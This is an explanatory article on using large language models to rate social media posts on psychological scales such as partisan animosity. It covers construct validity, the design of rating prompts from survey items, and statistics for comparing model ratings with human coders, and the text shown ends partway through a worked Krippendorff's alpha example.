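# Using language models to rate text on psychological scales

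## What it means to measure a psychological construct in a text

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text in response to instructions. Social scientists have begun to use LLMs to rate texts on psychological properties such as hatefulness, moral conviction or hostility between political parties. They describe the property, explain how to recognise it, and give the model a post or comment, and the model returns a number. The practice combines two older methods, building survey scales and coding texts by hand, and most of its vocabulary comes from survey research.

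Consider an invented Facebook post:

> The Democrats killed the road repair bill again. These crooks would sooner watch every bridge in the state fall down than let us have a win.

A research team wants to know how much partisan animosity this post expresses. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) defines partisan animosity as negative thoughts, feelings and behaviours towards a political out-group. Under the paper's scoring rules, the post gets a 3, the top of a three-point scale. The score is easy to get, and most of the work is in finding out what it means.

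### Constructs, items and codebooks

A construct is a property that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from indicators that they can observe. Partisan animosity, for example, might be inferred from a voter crossing the street to avoid a neighbour with the other party's lawn sign, or from the word "crooks" in a text. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, described a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

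Survey researchers measure a construct with scale items, each of which is one question or statement with its response options. The usual item for partisan animosity is a feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate how warmly they feel towards Democrats or Republicans from 0 to 100.

People can report their own feelings on a feeling thermometer, but a post has to be scored by raters. They need a codebook, which is a set of written rules for assigning scores to a text. Jia and colleagues' coders looked for partisan name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post with neither gets a 1, a post with one of them a 2, and a post with both a 3. The example post gets a 3 because "crooks" is name-calling and the collapsing bridges are exaggeration. If the writer had put "The Democrats voted down the road repair bill again, and I think they were wrong", the score would be 1. The same rules can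 go into a prompt, and a language model that uses them to score texts is called a model rater.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish several layers of measurement that machine-learning researchers tend to conflate. The first is the background concept, which is the full range of meanings people give a word. For partisan animosity this range is wide, because some political scientists measure dislike of one particular party and others measure dislike of partisanship in general. Researchers then narrow the background concept to a systematized concept by defining it explicitly and specifying which observable things count towards it. After that, they build instruments, such as a codebook, a prompt or a rule for adding up scores, and use them to obtain measurements.

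Separating the definition from the instrument matters when people disagree. A critic who thinks "crooks" is ordinary political talk disputes the definition, while one who thinks the model missed a joke disputes the instrument. Evidence that answers one critic may not answer the other. Wallach and colleagues cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models, as examples of tests built without an explicit definition. The tests' crowdworkers had only a general description of a stereotype, so they had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one.

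### What researchers test before they trust a scale

Reliability is the consistency of ratings across raters, items or repetitions. If one coder gives the bridge post a 3 and another gives it a 1, the codebook is too loose or somebody has misread it. Jia and colleagues' two coders agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected coefficient on which 1 is perfect agreement, was .895). Construct validity is the degree to which scores reflect the intended construct and not something else. Agreement between similar raters is weak evidence of validity, because two coders who both counted exclamation marks would also agree perfectly.

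Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, put reliability and validity on a single continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement when the methods are as different as possible. Comparing two runs of one model under the same prompt therefore tests reliability. A model and a human coder who use the same codebook are somewhat less similar methods, though both miss whatever the codebook leaves out. Comparing a post's score with its writer's own answer on a feeling thermometer would come much closer to testing validity, provided the score is meant to describe the writer.

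In Cronbach and Meehl's account, content validity requires the items to sample the whole domain the investigator cares about. The two-factor codebook misses some text that belongs to the concept and includes some that doesn't. "I don't expect honesty from a Democrat, and I haven't for years" contains no insult and no strong emotion, so a coder who applied the codebook literally would give it a 1. The same coder would have to give a 2 to "I cried in the car when the clinic bill passed, thank you to both parties", which is very emotional but not hostile. Wallach and colleagues call this requirement substantive validity, meaning that a definition should include the phenomena that belong to the concept and no others. Jia and colleagues expected others to refine their codebook, and gaps like these are the obvious place to begin.

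**Agreement among items.** If several items all measure dislike of the other party, respondents who express dislike on one should express it on the rest. Psychologists call this internal consistency. Cronbach and Meehl cautioned that high agreement supports validity only when the theory of the construct predicts it, and that it can even lower validity. Ten rewordings of "are they crooks?" would get almost identical answers but cover only a small part of animosity.

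*From Traces to Measures* (Simons, Wong and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model's ratings can be internally consistent and still leave doubt about what they measure. The researchers took 19 items from existing scales of attitude certainty, attitude importance and moral conviction, and had GPT-3.5 Instruct, an OpenAI model now several generations old, apply each one to 4,063 tweets. After they dropped the items that performed poorly, internal consistency ranged from .82 to .97, where researchers usually consider .8 good. They then compared the ratings with the stance each tweet took, expecting people who take a public side on an issue to hold stronger attitudes than people who take none. Tweets in favour of a cause did score higher than tweets with no stance, but tweets against a cause scored lower, although that difference was statistically significant only for importance. The prompts may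 have picked up strength of approval, or public opposition may be a poor sign of a strong attitude. Simons and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and the consistency figures gave no indication of either.

Newer models have a similar problem. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave nine recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a hate speech questionnaire that earlier researchers had built and tested with human raters. The models agreed well with one another on the item about violence (alpha .758), yet its response options did not work as a scale. Each step up to a higher option should require a more hateful comment, but the steps for this item followed no consistent order.

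**Convergent and discriminant validity.** Scores should correlate with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and less strongly with measures of different constructs (discriminant validity). Campbell and Fiske insisted on both, since a test can fail by correlating too highly with something it was supposed to differ from. Their method is to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more highly than measures of different traits by the same method.

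Ratings of different traits often do not measure different things. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, which Campbell and Fiske reprint, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at .74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only .13 with a word-association measure of courtesy. The children seem to have formed one general impression of each classmate and based their ratings of several traits on it, which psychologists call a halo effect.

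A model rater could easily do the same. Suppose a model and a group of human coders each score posts for partisan animosity and for rudeness. If the model's animosity scores follow its own rudeness scores more closely than they follow the coders' animosity scores, the team has measured rudeness and labeled it partisan animosity. Wallach and colleagues recommend a similar check for text that demeans social groups. They suggest comparing the scores with measures of hostile or negative text, and looking closely at texts known to be hostile without demeaning anyone. The equivalent here would be a furious post about an airline, which is rude but not partisan. Partisan animosity is usually rude, so the two scores should correlate somewhat, and a correlation near zero would be as suspicious as a very high one.

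As a simple version of the check, Simons and colleagues added a sentiment score to their analysis, and the link between their attitude scores and favourable tweets hardly changed. They also found a method effect, in which the items on importance split into two clusters, largely by whether they were worded positively or negatively. This often happens with human respondents too.

When researchers check one measure against another, the second measure can also be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's judgement, then learns that the psychiatrist had called an otherwise easygoing patient rigid because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Simons and colleagues argue that human ratings are also fallible, so a team should want its model to agree with them to a degree without trying to reproduce them.

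Wallach and colleagues list some further kinds of validity:

- *Face validity* is whether the definition and the scores look reasonable to an informed person. It is the weakest evidence and the quickest to get.
- *Hypothesis validity* is whether the scores bear out what researchers already know about the construct. Posts from campaign accounts should on average score higher than posts from a county roads department.
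- *Predictive validity* is whether the scores predict something outside the text that researchers know to be related, such as the share of angry reactions a post draws.
- *Consequential validity* concerns what follows when people use the scores. A platform that hides every 3 will also hide the voter who calls an official a crook and is right.

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that the task of validation is to state as definitely as possible how valid a test is, rather than to conclude that it "is valid".

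### The author, the text and the reader

The question of how much animosity the bridge post carries is ambiguous because it can be about the post's writer, its words, or its readers. Careful coding alone will not resolve this ambiguity.

Simons and colleagues rated authors by turning each survey item into a statement about the writer, such as that the writer feels sure of holding the right attitude on the issue. The model then rated its agreement with each statement. Such a rating can be wrong even when the model reads the text correctly. The writer of the bridge post, for example, may be a campaign employee who writes forty such posts a week and has nothing against Democrats.

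The attitude a text expresses does not depend on who wrote it. In their running example, Wallach and colleagues want to know how much demeaning language an LLM-based system produces, and they propose counting patterns such as comparisons of a social group to an animal. The system's own attitude, if it has one, is not part of what they measure.

Jia and colleagues started with a scale that rates people, and chose to rate each post by how much it would promote the attitude in its readers. Their coders, however, looked at wording. Name-calling is a clue to how a post will affect readers, but the effect can only be observed in the readers themselves, and it can differ from one to another. A Republican might finish the bridge post thinking less of Democrats, a Democrat might finish it thinking less of Republicans, and someone else might just find it in poor taste.

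*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day field experiment on X. The researchers moved posts high in antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity (AAPA, a set of eight variables from political science) up or down in participants' feeds. They separately measured participants' affective polarization, meaning their dislike of the opposing side. This design can show whether ratings that describe posts accurately also predict how those posts affect readers, which a study that only compares a model with human coders cannot do.

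### Why a survey scale's validity stays with the survey

Jia and colleagues chose the scale behind their codebook partly for its good record, which included a study by Voelkel and colleagues of 25 interventions with 32,059 participants. That record does not show that ratings of posts are valid. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". When a respondent marks 10 on the thermometer, the researcher infers that the respondent dislikes the other party, and the evidence for the scale supports inferences of that kind. When a post is rated 3 under the codebook, the researcher instead infers something about the post or its audience.

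When the survey measure is adapted to rate text, an outside judge replaces self-report, and three levels replace a hundred degrees of warmth. Jia and colleagues also added "emotion or exaggeration", which was not part of the survey measure, while drawing up the coding scheme. Cronbach and Meehl held that any rescoring or new interpretation of a test needs fresh data, and Wallach and colleagues ask for the same whenever an instrument is used for a new purpose or population. The survey scale still supplies a definition that other researchers have already debated and items to adapt, though a published scale may itself be poorly validated. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers ever carried out the tests Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

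### How researchers scored text before

Trained human coders are the oldest instrument. They learn the codebook, practise on sample texts, compare their scores and revise the rules. The work is slow. Scoring Jia and colleagues' 405 posts once on eight variables takes 3,240 separate judgements.

Word-count dictionaries are much cheaper. A researcher lists the words that signal a category, and a program counts them the same way every time. But the program ignores context, so it counts "crooks" the same way in the bridge post and in "they called us crooks, and they had a point". Trained classifiers handle context better. People label a set of examples, and a statistical model learns to reproduce the labels. The model can then score millions of texts, but a new construct or a changed definition generally requires new labels and retraining.

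Prompting a model removes most of that expense. Simons and colleagues ran 77,197 prompts for about 15 dollars, roughly a fiftieth of a cent per rating, without training a model. If a team decides that "emotion or exaggeration" was a mistake, it can delete a line from the prompt and rerun everything the same afternoon.

Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues worry about that ease in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*. They compare the rush to use LLMs with the early years of brain imaging, when careless statistics could find significant brain activity in a dead salmon, and they warn against treating LLMs as a universal solution for text analysis. Part of the danger is losing a safeguard of the slower method. When coders in a pilot round disagree, complain or ask what a rule means, the team learns that the rule is ambiguous. GPT-3.5 strayed from the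 response options 5 times in those 77,197 prompts and answered the rest, including the prompts built on items that Simons and colleagues later threw out.

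## Turning a survey scale into a rating prompt

A team that adapts a survey scale for rating text is building a new instrument out of tested parts. The work usually goes in this order:

1. Choose a construct that survey researchers have already defined and tested.
2. Decide which property of a text the score will describe.
3. Rewrite the survey items as features that a rater can find in a text.
4. Set the response categories.
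5. Write the prompt.
6. Refine it on a set of development texts.
7. Freeze the wording, the model and its settings.
8. Test the frozen version on texts that nobody looked at while refining it.

The study by Jia and colleagues is a good example because it prints all eight of its prompts in full. It used a March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is long out of date, but anyone can check the prompts for gaps without running a model.

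### The construct and its eight variables

The eight variables come from *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2024). A megastudy is an experiment that compares many treatments in one large sample. Jia and colleagues did not claim that these were the only attitudes worth measuring or that the existing measures were perfect.

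| Variable | Definition | What the survey asks, for example | Features listed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of opposing partisans | How warmly do you feel towards the other party? | Name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Willingness to give up democratic principles for partisan gain | Should your party reject the result of an election it loses? | Support for such practices; name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
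| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violence against the other side | Is violence justified if the other party wins more races? | Support for such violence; name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Willingness to overlook undemocratic practices to get one's own side elected | Would you vote for a candidate who wanted to reject a lost election? | Support for such candidates; name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
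| Opposition to bipartisanship | Resistance to working across party lines | Should the two parties' representatives work together? | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | Can you trust most people? | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration |
| Social distance | Resistance to personal contact with the other side | Would you be comfortable with close friends from the other party? | Terms that increase distrust, hate or prejudice; emotion or exaggeration; events that damage communities |
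| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Scepticism about facts that favour the other side | Did the other party's president win the election lawfully? | One-sided facts or a stance on a controversial issue; emotion or exaggeration |

The survey questions above are paired with the definitions they fit, but three of them seem to be in the wrong rows of Jia and colleagues' table. The table pairs the question about trusting most people with opposition to bipartisanship, the one about close friends with social distrust, and the one about representatives working together with social distance. None of the three appears in the prompts, so the error probably didn't affect any ratings. A team that copied its items from this table would repeat the error, which is a reason to take items from the original questionnaire.

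According to Jia and colleagues' summary of the megastudy, almost all the treatments lowered partisan animosity, but only several lowered support for undemocratic practices or for partisan violence. Attitudes that respond differently to the same treatment are probably distinct, so a team should look at the eight scores separately before adding them up.

### What the score describes

Jia and colleagues had their coders rate each post by its likely effect on readers, but in their prompt they asked for "the following message's partisan animosity" and did not mention an audience. For the ten-day field experiment on X reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) instead asked whether messages "express" the attitude.

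The three wordings can lead to different ratings of a post like this invented one: "Last night a Republican councillor called his opponents vermin. He should apologise." The writer expresses no animosity. The post does contain name-calling, but it is the councillor's, and Democrats who read it may well think worse of Republicans. If the prompt doesn't specify which of these to rate, different models may rate different ones.

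The team also has to decide what counts as the text to be rated. When a post on X linked to an article, Piccardi and colleagues added the headline and description from the link preview, and when it quoted another post, they added the quoted words, each behind a short label. Without these additions, a post that just said "Disgraceful." above a quotation would give the model almost nothing to rate. But when a user quotes an insult to object to it, the post's score partly reflects the insult.

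### From survey items to features

Survey items ask respondents for their own judgements, such as how justified violence would be, so a rating prompt has to give the rater something to look for in the text instead. Partisan violence is the clearest example. *Ambivalent attitudes promote support for extreme political actions* describes four questions from a survey of 5,900 Americans in late 2019. Two ask how justified it is for the respondent's own party to use violence, either to advance its goals or if the other party wins the next presidential election. The other two ask how often it is justified to threaten the other party's politicians or harass its members online. Jia and colleagues' prompt lists very similar acts as examples of partisan violence.

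One example in the prompt differs in meaning from the survey item it was based on. The item, as Jia and colleagues quote it, is about violence in response to the other party winning more races, but the example reads as violence used to win more races. The change may have done no harm, since a post that threatens a riot after a defeat would probably still count under the other examples. Still, a team will only catch such changes by comparing the prompt with the questionnaire.

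Other features don't come from any survey item. The coders took "emotion or exaggeration" from the posts, and it is in all eight prompts. Name-calling is in six. Reading real posts is a sensible way to find features, since the people who wrote the survey didn't have to consider how contempt is expressed on Facebook. But a feature that counts towards every variable will raise all eight scores together, whatever the post is about.

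Rewriting a survey scale as a prompt can also change what it measures. Social distance means not wanting contact with people from the other party, as in "I won't have a Republican at my wedding". The prompt for social distance instructs the model to look for terms that increase distrust or hate, and for events that damage communities, such as a mass shooting. A post about a shooting may be unrelated to how anyone feels about contact with the other party.

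*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends measuring a complex construct with several prompts that cover its different facets, because a single item is too unreliable. The paper is about questionnaires that researchers give to models about the models' own traits, but this recommendation also applies to rating text. By that standard, all eight variables are measured weakly, because each has only one prompt.

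### Response categories and the prompt

Jia and colleagues used the same three-point scale for all eight variables, so the ratings add up to a total between 8 and 24. The scale can't record the opposite of an attitude, so a post that praises a bipartisan bill gets a 1 for opposition to bipartisanship, the same as a post about a bake sale. That is acceptable for finding harmful posts, but it would hide any benefit from friendly ones.

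The lowest category also has to take in posts that give no information either way. *Scaling Technology Acceptance Analysis with Large Language Model (LLM) Annotation Systems* (Smolinski, Januszewicz and Winiarski, 2024) adds a separate code for such cases. Models rated 15 reviews of refurbished iPhones on four variables from research on technology acceptance, from 1 (clearly negative) to 5 (clearly positive), with a 0 for reviews that gave too little information. In the run printed in the paper, GPT-4 gave 14 of the 15 reviews a 0 for social influence, which is roughly whether other people encourage the reviewer to use the product. Without that code, the model would have had to rate those reviews somewhere on the scale, quite possibly at 3, and anyone who read the averages would have thought that customers were neutral about social influence. The 0s have to be left out of the averages because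 they don't represent a quantity.

Jia and colleagues' prompt has five parts:

- an instruction to rate the message on one named variable from 1 to 3
- a definition of the variable, usually one line long
- the list of features to look for
- the rule that turns combinations of features into a score
- the output format, which is the rating, a separator and then the reason

All of this goes into the system message, the part of the input that holds standing instructions. The post follows as the user's message. A program then picks out the number from the model's reply. The team ran a separate prompt for each of the eight variables.

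### Development texts, freezing and testing

Jia and colleagues collected 10,000 political posts published on public Facebook pages in January 2023 and chose 405 for their coders from across the levels of engagement. They used 205 of these to revise the prompts and held back the other 200 until the wording was final. This split guards against overestimating how well the prompts agree with the coders. If a team tries twenty wordings and keeps the one that agrees best with its coders, part of that agreement is luck and will not carry over to new posts.

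The split doesn't help with attitudes that hardly ever occur. The coders gave 99 percent of the test posts a 1 for support for undemocratic practices and for support for undemocratic candidates. That leaves about two posts on each variable with higher scores, which is too few to refine or test a prompt. Jia and colleagues sampled for a range of engagement, but a team that cares about a rare attitude would also have to search for posts likely to contain it and put some in each half. Agreement on this enriched sample will differ from agreement on an ordinary feed, so the team should report the two separately.

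Freezing the prompt also means fixing the model, since a provider may change or withdraw a model at any time. *Augmenting Rating-Scale Measures with Text-Derived Items Using the Information-Determined Scoring (IDS) Framework* (2025) reports scoring students' writing for depression with a DeepSeek model that anyone can download and keep. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choices, to 0. Jia and colleagues used a date-stamped version of GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.7.

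A test on unseen texts covers only the version tested. Piccardi and colleagues cite Jia and colleagues' agreement with human coders as evidence that a model can identify the eight variables, but they had changed the wording, response options, model and platform. The definitions had also changed slightly. The earlier prompts define support for undemocratic candidates as a willingness to ignore "undemocratic practices" to get one's own side elected, and the later prompts replace that phrase with "democratic practices". The earlier wording describes a voter who overlooks what a candidate does, while the later wording could describe a voter who doesn't value democratic rules to begin with. This difference may well not affect the ratings, but the earlier test can't show that.

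### What the published rules do with two posts

The quickest way to find gaps in a rubric is to make up awkward posts and apply the rules word by word. Neither of the posts below comes from Jia and colleagues, and the scores are the result of a literal reading of their prompts, without any model. The calm post is:

> If the count goes against our party in November, we should decline to accept it and stay in office. I have thought it over and this seems the better course.

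The angry post is:

> Those Republican clowns forgot to salt the roads AGAIN. I have been stuck on this hill since the dawn of time!!!

| Variable | Calm post | Angry post |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 1 | 3 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | no score defined | 2 |
| Support for partisan violence | 1 | 2 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 1 | no score defined |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | 1 | 3 |
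| Social distrust | 1 | 3 |
| Social distance | 1 | no score defined |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | 2 | 2 |
| Total, with 1 to 3 for each gap | 9 to 11 | 17 to 21 |

The calm post plainly supports an undemocratic practice, but the rules have no score for support without name-calling or emotion. A post gets a 1 if it has none of the three features, a 2 if it has name-calling or emotion but doesn't support the practice, and a 3 if it has all three. The model will still return a number, but the rules don't determine which one. Two human coders would probably have discussed such a post and agreed on a score, but a prompt contains only what the team wrote down.

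The rules for undemocratic candidates have the opposite gap. They give a 2 for support without name-calling or emotion, but have no score for name-calling or emotion without support, which is what the angry post contains. For social distance, "clowns" arguably counts as a term that increases distrust, and the post is emotional, but unsalted roads are not really the kind of event the prompt is meant to cover. The rules have scores only for hostile terms alone and for all three features together. Four of the eight variables have three features each, which can occur in eight combinations per variable. The rules leave 16 of those 32 combinations without a score.

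The totals are a bigger problem than the gaps. However a model fills the gaps, a complaint about road salt scores at least six points higher than a proposal to ignore an election. A feed that moves high-scoring posts down, as the feeds in Jia and colleagues' experiments did, would demote the complaint well before the proposal. The complaint even gets a 2 for partisan violence, which on the paper's scale is supposed to mean that some is present. Some of the individual scores are debatable (a reader might call road salt a controversial issue), but small changes to them would not eliminate the difference between the two totals.

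One fix is to score attitude and tone separately. The prompt for undemocratic practices would then cover only whether the post opposes, mentions or supports such a practice, and name-calling would be a separate variable. The team could still add the two scores afterwards, and could also see which contributed more to the total.

The angry post gets the same score for opposition to bipartisanship and for social distrust because the two prompts list the same features and rules. They differ only in the variable's name and its one-line definition. A coder who went by the features alone would give every post the same score on both variables, so the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly. The prompts therefore fail Campbell and Fiske's requirement that different traits produce different scores, even before anyone collects data. If a model does rate the two differently, the difference comes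 from the names, the definitions or chance.

The definitions alone may be enough to separate the two. Piccardi and colleagues used them without any list of name-calling or emotion, then examined which variables tended to appear in the same posts. Opposition to bipartisanship formed its own group, while social distrust was grouped with partisan animosity, social distance and biased evaluation of facts. This is only suggestive, since the posts and the model were also different. The remaining group contained undemocratic practices, undemocratic candidates and partisan violence. The prompts may be partly responsible for that grouping, because the examples of undemocratic practices and of undemocratic candidates both include encouraging political violence.

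### Three formats for the prompt

Researchers use three prompt formats. Jia and colleagues used a codebook prompt, Piccardi and colleagues gave the model little more than a definition, and Sachdeva and Boudol copied a questionnaire into the prompt unchanged.

| | Jia and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues | Sachdeva and Boudol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Definition, features and scoring rule | Question and definition, with examples for some variables | Survey questions with their response options |
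| Answer | 1 to 3, then a reason | YES or NO | One letter per question |
| One call covers | One variable, one post | One variable, up to ten posts | All questions, one comment |
| Combined score | Sum, 8 to 24 | Number of YES answers, 0 to 8 | Statistical model of all answers |

The codebook format makes the scoring rules explicit, so a critic can point to the line that is wrong, as above, and the team can change it. But it also ties the score to surface features, and a model that follows the rules will reproduce their errors.

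A bare definition has no missing combinations, because the model has to answer YES or NO for every post. The calm post should get a YES for support for undemocratic practices, which it could not get under the codebook. But the team gives up control over how the model understands phrases like "dislike for opposing partisans", and has no rule to inspect when an answer looks odd. The result also depends on how the team adds up the answers. Piccardi and colleagues classified a post as AAPA if it got at least four YES answers, so the calm post, with one or perhaps two, would not qualify. A post that was hostile, distrustful, distancing and one-sided would qualify without supporting anything undemocratic. Those four variables tended to occur together in their data, and three of them were the most common of the eight, so such posts may make up a good share of what the experiment called AAPA.

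Copying the questionnaire's items verbatim let Sachdeva and Boudol compare each model's answers with those of thousands of human raters. This worked because the items were already about comments. One, for instance, asks whether the comment is respectful towards the group it targets. The items in the megastudy are about the respondent. If a team pasted "How would you rate Democrats?" into a prompt along with a post, the model might well answer the question directly or refuse to answer, instead of rating the post's writer. Such items need at least to be reworded as statements about the writer, as Simons and colleagues did with theirs.

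A team can try several prompt formats before deciding which to keep. The depression study in *Augmenting Rating-Scale Measures with Text-Derived Items Using the Information-Determined Scoring (IDS) Framework* used four prompts with the same aim. Depending on the prompt, the model compared the student with a typical peer, rated clinical concern, agreed or disagreed with a statement about the student's emotional state, or picked a level from a descriptive rubric. Each student had written answers to 13 tasks, and the researchers treated every pairing of task and prompt as a separate candidate item, for a total of 52. They could then keep or drop each item individually, much as survey researchers do with questions.

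### Calls, categories and repetition

Advice on prompting often concerns the text around the task, such as whether to tell the model that it is an expert. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) distinguishes this wrapper text from the decision the model is asked to make. The paper argues that if the wrapper has little effect on the scores and the decision has a large one, then general advice to write better prompts is too broad, and a team should spend its time specifying exactly what the model should decide. The evidence on individual prompt choices is still patchy.

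**One item per call or many.** Sachdeva and Boudol asked nine recent models all their questions in one call, then asked eight of them the questions one at a time. They compared the models' severity, meaning how high a model's threshold is for assigning a more hateful category. The order of the models from lenient to severe stayed much the same (rank correlation .854), and six of the eight shifted by less than 0.2 on a log-odds scale. With separate calls, MiniMax M2.5's severity fell by 0.63, which multiplies the odds of its picking the more hateful of two neighbouring options by about 1.9. The severity of Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest of the group on a general capability index, rose by 1.16, which cuts those odds to less than a third of what they were. The choice may not matter much with a strong current model, but a team can't tell beforehand whether its own model will be stable.

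Piccardi and colleagues instead put ten posts into each call, because their participants were waiting for a feed to load. This cut the number of requests for ten posts from 80 to 8. A model that reads ten posts together may rate them relative to one another, so that a mild insult scores lower among nine furious posts than it would alone. The system also stored each post's score and reused it whenever the post reappeared, which would have preserved any such effect. If a call took longer than eight seconds, the system recorded the variable as absent, so a slow connection could lower a post's score but not raise it.

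**Item order.** When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed most of their questions, the severity of the four least capable models rose significantly. However, their original printed prompt also gives an example of dehumanizing language that the reversed version leaves out, so order may not account for the whole difference. Such slips are easy to make, so it helps to compare prompt versions line by line before running them.

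**Number of categories.** Models do not use the categories on a scale evenly, so a scale with more categories can look more precise than it is. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) describes ratings of people's overall experience, from 0 to 10, that cluster on a few values and avoid both ends of the scale. On such a scale, the difference between a 7 and an 8 may reflect the model's habits more than the text. Humans have trouble with fine distinctions too. The researchers who built the hate speech questionnaire merged the five options for the genocide item into two after human raters failed to use the five consistently. For Sachdeva and Boudol's models, the options for the dehumanization and genocide items were disordered, as they were for the violence item, while milder items such as sentiment and respect worked. They recommend merging neighbouring options. With only YES or NO,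 however, a sneer and a tirade can get the same rating. Adding up several such answers restores some gradation, provided the items differ enough from one another.

**Reasoning before or after the score.** A language model generates each word based only on the text before it. Jia and colleagues ask for the rating before the reason, so the reason cannot have influenced the rating. The reason can still help a team notice that the model misread a joke, but it is poor evidence of how the model arrived at the rating. If the model listed the features it found before giving a score, the list could affect the score. Many newer models reason before giving any visible answer. Sachdeva and Boudol set this reasoning to a medium level where they could, and told the models to return only the letters, without an explanation. Neither study compared the two orders on the same texts, so a team has to try both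 on its own development set.

**Worked examples.** All three formats are zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contains no posts with their correct scores. A few scored posts could help fill the gaps in the codebook, and the calm post above would make a good one. The team should take them from the development set or write them itself, because a test post that has appeared in the prompt is no longer unseen. Examples may also bias the ratings. If every example of partisan animosity insults Democrats, the model may become worse at recognising insults to Republicans. None of the three teams tested how adding examples would change the ratings.

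Running the same prompt several times and averaging the answers reduces random variation, which was considerable in older models. Smolinski and colleagues ran their prompt 50 times on the same 15 reviews. For one review, GPT-4's most frequent rating of the phone's ease of use came up in only 34 percent of the runs, and its highest and lowest ratings were four points apart. Lowering the temperature made the ratings more consistent. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) reports far steadier results from five runs on a different kind of text. The intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement between runs, was between .994 and .996, and using the median of the five runs instead of the mean made almost no difference.

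When ratings are this consistent, more runs add cost and very little information. They also can't fix the rules. A model that rates the calm post 1 in all five runs has still missed the one thing the prompt was supposed to find. The team would learn more by wording the rule differently in each of the five calls, because disagreement among the ratings would show which posts the definition fails to settle.

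## Checking the model's ratings against human raters

Once the team has frozen the prompt, human coders and the model score the same unseen posts, and the team compares the two sets of scores. Most papers report this comparison as one or two numbers. The same ratings can do very well on one statistic and very poorly on another, so it is best to choose the statistic before seeing the results.

### What the common statistics measure

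**Percent agreement** is the share of posts on which two raters give the same score. It does not correct for agreement by chance. If two coders each label a random 90 percent of posts "no name-calling" without reading them, they will still agree on about 82 percent.

**Cohen's kappa** removes the agreement that luck would produce:

> κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters kept their own category rates but assigned categories at random. For the two coders who never read the posts, both are .82, so kappa is 0.

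**Krippendorff's alpha** applies the same idea to disagreement:

> α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between scores for the same post. D_e is the average disagreement between two scores drawn at random from all the raters' scores. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing scores. The team can also choose how much each mismatch counts. In the nominal version, every mismatch counts the same. The interval version squares the difference, so a 1 against a 3 counts four times as much as a 1 against a 2. The ordinal version is for scores that have an order but no fixed distance between steps.

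The **intraclass correlation** (ICC) is the share of the variation in numerical scores that comes from real differences between posts, as opposed to raters and error. **Spearman's rank correlation** compares only the order in which two raters put the posts. **F1** measures how well the model finds posts in one category, taking the human labels as correct. It combines precision (the share of the model's flagged posts that humans also flagged) with recall (the share of the humans' flagged posts that the model found):

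> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Statistic | Use it for | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | A first look, next to another statistic | Luck, and a model that misses every rare case |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters and unordered categories; a weighted version suits ordered ones | The size of a disagreement, unless weighted |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories or ordered scores, any number of raters | How few posts the result may depend on |
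| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | A constant gap between raters, in some versions |
| Spearman's correlation | Rankings, such as the order of a feed | A model that scores everything too high or too low |
| F1 | Finding posts in one particular category | Errors in the human labels |

Different statistics can give very different results for the same ratings. If a human coder scores four posts 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale and the model scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, percent agreement is zero, but Spearman's correlation is 1 because the order is the same. Krippendorff's alpha for interval data is .71. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1 in the version that measures consistency and .77 in the version that measures absolute agreement, so readers need to know which version a paper reports.

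Whether the constant gap matters depends on how the team will use the scores. A feed that only sorts posts by score would show them in the same order with either rater. A platform that hides every post scored 4 or above would hide one post under the human scores and two under the model's.

### A rare attitude

Suppose a team checks 200 posts for support for undemocratic practices. The human coder marks 2 posts as showing it, and the model marks none. They agree on 198 posts, or 99 percent. Nominal alpha takes three steps:

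1. The observed disagreement is 2/200 = 0.01.
2. There are 400 scores in all, 2 of them "present" and 398 "absent". The chance that two scores drawn at random differ is 2 × (2/400) × (398/399) = 0.009975.
3. Alpha is 1 − 0.01/0.009975, or about −0.003.

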